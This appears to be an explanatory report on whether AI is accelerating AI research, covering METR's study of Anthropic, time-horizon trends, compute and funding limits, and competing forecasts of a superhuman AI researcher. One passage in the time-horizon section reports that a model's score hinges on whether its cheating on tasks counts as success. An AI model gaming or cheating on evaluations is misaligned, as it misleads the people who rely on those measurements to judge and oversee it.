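METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting researchers, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

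Progress can speed up for reasons other than feedback. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A better idea from human researchers could have caused this acceleration without any help from AI.

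Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's figure of 80 percent. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments as well as for training. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55 percent of the gain, and 55 percent of 80 percent is 44 percent. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

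This objection matters because a self-sustaining feedback loop has to speed up progress without extra chips from outside. But the objection relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. Figures for how the company's experimental compute actually grew would help settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that doubling overall progress would also take much more than a doubling of researchers' labour. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.) Better algorithms and more training compute both raise capabilities. If each used to provide half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally to algorithmic progress, tripling its pace takes nine times as much labour.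 Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster.

Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The match is not very reassuring, because the polls are poor evidence and the calculation assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, a much smaller gain in labour would be enough.

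### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite, giving a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledging that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged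 that the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in an amended securities filing that it had. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a prediction by people with unusually good information, not a second measurement of a doubling. Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

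The factor of 2 is a threshold for safety policy, not a mathematical threshold for self-sustaining feedback. Acceleration could sustain itself at a lower speed or fail to at a higher one.

### A faster pace or a rising one

METR's finding is compatible with the 15 percent test because feedback can double the pace of progress while remaining below the threshold. Suppose that the supply of human researchers and chips keeps growing at a steady rate, which by itself would make algorithms three times as efficient each year. With a reproduction number of 0.5, each doubling of efficiency leads to another half a doubling, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Including the first, these add up to two doublings, so efficiency eventually grows ninefold a year instead of threefold and stays at that rate. If the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing, progress would gradually fade.

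In Cotra's example, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress, which would make the reproduction number about 0.67. That is higher than the 0.56 from the fourfold poll, but still below 1.

METR's method can't distinguish such a one-off speed-up from a self-sustaining acceleration. It fits a single straight line to the scores since October 2025, so it estimates the average pace for the year, not whether the pace was still rising at the end. Staff and chips also grew throughout that year. A laboratory that had moved to a new steady speed could have produced the same 1.9 as one at the start of an intelligence explosion.

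Burtsev suggests comparing several generations of models to see how much each adds to research and how much harder the next advance has become. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, compute or data serious enough to stop progress in the next 12 months, which makes further acceleration more likely. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in that assessment.

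### Progress that a computer can check

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and its index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check. Some parts of AI research are easy to check too. In Anthropic's speed test, for example, a change counts as an improvement if it reduces the running time and passes a set of correctness checks. It's much harder to check whether a research direction is promising, or whether a method that works in a small model will work in a large one.

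An acceleration could stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be concentrated in software, games, mathematics and other fields where results are easy to check, with slower progress in messier fields.

Their model gives a condition for such an acceleration to spread to broad capabilities. Let p be the growth exponent for algorithmic efficiency, and let s describe how the benefit of better algorithms for broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. If the benefit shrinks, s is negative. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates when p is above 1, but broad capabilities accelerate only when p + s is above 1.

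Suppose p is 1.2 and s is −0.3. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then raises its growth rate by 15 percent, while the benefit for broad capabilities falls by 19 percent. Multiplying 1.15 by 0.81 gives 0.93, so broad capabilities grow 7 percent more slowly after each doubling, even though the algorithms improve faster. A laboratory could see its coding and mathematics scores rise at an accelerating rate while its models improved only gradually at running a business or caring for patients.

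A narrow system might also discover something that ends the imbalance, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, but nobody has measured s. The nearest evidence is from Anthropic, whose models' success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, which have no clear specification, rose from about 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. Improvement has therefore not been confined to problems with precise goals. However, another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and all the work was done at a computer inside an AI company.

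## How forecasters extrapolate AI trends and why they disagree

METR's study of Anthropic covers the recent past. To say anything about the next few years, forecasters extend a trend, and most of them start from one of these:

| Trend | Recent growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading models | 4- to 5-fold | 5 to 6 months |
| Total capacity of AI chips | about 3.3-fold | about 7 months |
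| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3-fold or more | under 8 months |
| METR's time horizon | about 10-fold | 3.6 months |

If training compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold. The time horizon measures what the resulting models can do.

METR calculates a model's time horizon by measuring or estimating how long each task in a large set takes a human expert, then fitting a curve to the model's success rate at tasks of different lengths. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model can do eight hours of a professional's job. The tasks are mostly programming tasks with clear goals, and the people whom METR times know as little about each project as a new contractor would.

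GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months, from METR's estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

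The exact values are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. When METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The results also depend on how cheating is scored. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours for that model if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. That difference equals about 16 months of progress at the current pace. METR added much longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

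### One trend, three futures

Suppose the horizon was one work week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months. If feedback from AI research makes each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. If the growth rate of compute halves after a year and the horizon's growth rate halves too, later doublings take 7.2 months.

| Work that takes a person | Trend continues | Trend bends upwards | Trend slows |
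|---|---|---|---|
| One month (4 weeks) | June 2027 | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| One year (50 weeks) | July 2028 | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| Ten years | July 2029 | September 2028 | April 2031 |

Both versions give the same forecast for month-long tasks, so the first half of 2027 will probably not show which is right. For ten-year tasks, their forecasts differ by more than two and a half years. In the accelerating version, the horizon mathematically becomes infinite in November 2029. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend much past one work-month, because automated research could speed it up and a compute shortage could slow it.

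The slower version uses a rule from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, but with compute for experiments as the input instead of researchers. In steady growth, this gives

growth rate of time horizon = ε(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

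Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of more training compute, and λ/β is the indirect effect through the better algorithms that more experiments produce. If ε, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same training methods but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with some levelling off at the top. The researchers then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. They projected that models would reach month-long tasks four years later than the trend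 implied at 50 percent reliability (2033 instead of 2029) and seven years later at 80 percent. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period.

The study is a good guide to how much a slowdown could matter, but it excludes a software-only explosion by assumption, because adding researchers has no effect in its main model. Its dates already look late, since the horizon now doubles about twice as fast as it did in the study's data. Unless OpenAI's compute has also grown much faster, the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth has changed.

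*METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, gives a possible reason. Companies had begun to use far more compute for reinforcement learning, and while it was still a small share of their total compute, they could increase it faster than the total. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, the same rate the post described, so the slowdown had not shown up by November.

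### Chips, power and money

Sceptical forecasters argue that AI has improved so fast because companies multiplied inputs such as computing power, which they can't do forever. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in computing power will slow because larger investments take longer to complete. A laboratory can rent less than $30 million worth of chips almost at once. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three years, and a new advanced chip factory, at an investment of about $300 billion, takes four to five years.

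If a company raises its investment tenfold and waits a year and a half to see the result before doing so again, investment grows 4.6-fold a year. With a wait of four and a half years, it grows only 1.7-fold a year. Companies can avoid the wait only by committing money before they see results.

Money also limits growth in compute. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to 1.8 times as much capital spending for 2026 as in 2025. Five more years of such growth would bring their combined spending to about $14 trillion a year, more than a tenth of current world output. Cheaper computing would let compute grow faster than spending, and an AI boom could enlarge the economy, but ordinary economic growth couldn't support such spending increases for long.

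So the objection about inputs is sound, but it's unclear when input growth will slow. If compute growth slows in 2028, before AI can do most research, progress will slow too. If AI has already taken over the research by then, better software could make up for some of the missing chips, though the limits on experiments described earlier would still apply.

### The forecasts themselves

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the most detailed recent forecast. It predicts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They see a 35 to 65 percent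 chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

They reached their dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the research gain per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
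| Simulate the feedback, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on METR's report and on figures from Anthropic, and an error in those would move most of the dates together. In August, even the most aggressive version of the simulation gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now think has happened. Keeping only the few runs that match the speed-up is reasonable if the model is basically right and reality was unusual, but if the model is wrong, those runs may be a poor guide too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion.

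AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a lot. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, placed an intelligence explosion in 2027, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had already moved his median to 2028. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His median changed little in August, and by November the whole group expected even the automation of research in 2027.

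Forecasters disagree partly because small changes in a feedback model have large effects on its forecast. Critics of the *AI 2027* model, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that its results depend on how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and past data fit several answers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded another weakness, which is that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace all programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, which is more directly relevant but harder to measure.

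Other forecasts also focus on the next few years. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to a November 2026 Nextgov/FCW article. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60 percent chance that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

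These forecasts concern different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. For example, an AI could build its successor under the direction of a few people without being better than the best researchers. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, however, two groups answered the same question. AI experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029, while superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 percent. METR later estimated a speedup of about twofold for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, which makes 8 percent look low but doesn't settle the question.

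### S-curves and runaway loops

Sceptics point out that exponential growth eventually levels off, and that the first part of such an S-curve looks exponential. METR gives this resemblance as its reason for not fitting an S-curve to the time horizon, because small differences in early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect a slowdown, but it doesn't show when one will come. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold would delay the slowdown by only ten doublings, or three years at the current pace.

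METR also tested whether growth was faster than exponential. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The doubling time has since fallen, though this could again be a one-off speed-up rather than a self-sustaining one.

Forecasters who start from historical frequencies have another reason for doubt, which is that few feedback loops have ever produced runaway growth. The supply of engineers didn't keep pace in chip design, and neither did family size in world population growth. History is therefore a fair guide as long as AI research still includes a slow step done by humans.

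### Benchmarks and real work

The time horizon may also be a bad measure of the work that matters. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic, because a model rarely has to deal with other people, save resources or live with the consequences of a mistake, and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar, and that a program can be very good at coding without being generally intelligent. These are fair criticisms of using the horizon to predict the automation of all jobs. They matter less for AI research, much of which is programming, although unreliable work still wastes researchers' time.

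Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses better evidence, the results OpenAI and Google have published for their models on real tasks inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-style estimates based on the models' general capability scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

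Some of that gap comes from the way METR times its tasks. An expert who knows a project well may finish up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, which would leave a gap of three- to fourfold. If horizons on real tasks doubled every 3.6 months, even a 40-fold gap would put them only about 19 months behind. More seriously, Naam found that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' curves implied. A few months is a short record, and researchers may have given the better models harder tasks of the same length. But if the slower growth continues, forecasts based on the time horizon are years too early.

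METR's November update supports the same conclusion. It included tasks that require judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't find any of the evaluations designed by AI useful. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so this is direct evidence that models couldn't yet take over that part of it.

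The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest sceptical case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to use them well. Electricity took decades to go through these stages. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity rose only after they redesigned whole factories, nearly forty years after Edison's first power station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations, laws and habits also have to change.

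This is a strong argument against expecting the whole economy to change within a year or two of a breakthrough. It is weaker against feedback inside AI companies, which can use a new model before anyone outside has seen it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI will need experience of real work to become good at it, and that companies can gather this experience only as fast as they can safely let AI act. That would slow the spread of AI from code to medicine or management, even if AI research sped up.

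### Cautious forecasts that progress overtook

Sceptics have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI achieved that result in July 2025.

Forecasters who expected fast progress have also been too cautious. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* calculated that AI would take four years to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability if the length of tasks it could complete doubled every 170 days. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about four hours at that reliability. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long tasks around the end of 2027.

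Another group estimated how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it expected 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model could probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, though it was close to the limit of what the test could measure. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected the feedback from AI progress to produce a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

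The verdict on a forecast can change quickly, as it did for *AI 2027*. In the spring of 2026, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts, its authors estimated that AI was boosting research only 17 percent as much as they had predicted for that date. By November, they calculated from METR's report that the boost was five months ahead of the scenario. The comparison relies on one company and an uncertain estimate, but dismissing the scenario in spring because of the 17 percent figure would have been too hasty.

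These cases are good evidence that forecasters have underestimated how fast test results improve, but weaker evidence that the acceleration will continue. Forecasts can be too low for years and then too high once growth in compute slows. Anthropic made a bold prediction that can soon be checked. It said it expected "powerful AI", which it compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave its own version of that prediction about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

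### What became of the older predictions

The best-known predictions of an intelligence explosion or a singularity came with dates, and several of those have passed:

| Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, in the twentieth century | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Failed |
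| Vinge, 1993: surprising if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001: $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain around 2023 | Failed by his own measure |
| Kurzweil, 2005: AI passes a demanding Turing test by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity in 2045 | Open |

Good was wrong about when people could build the first ultraintelligent machine. His claim about what would follow remains untested because nobody has built one. Both points also apply to Vinge, whose thirty-year forecast ended in 2023, when the best models still failed at many things most adults can do. His wider range, which runs to 2030, includes most of the dates forecasters now give.

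Kurzweil's record is mixed. His forecasts for computing prices and economic growth failed. Most AI researchers thought his date for the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, was far too early when he chose it, but it now looks reasonable. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews.
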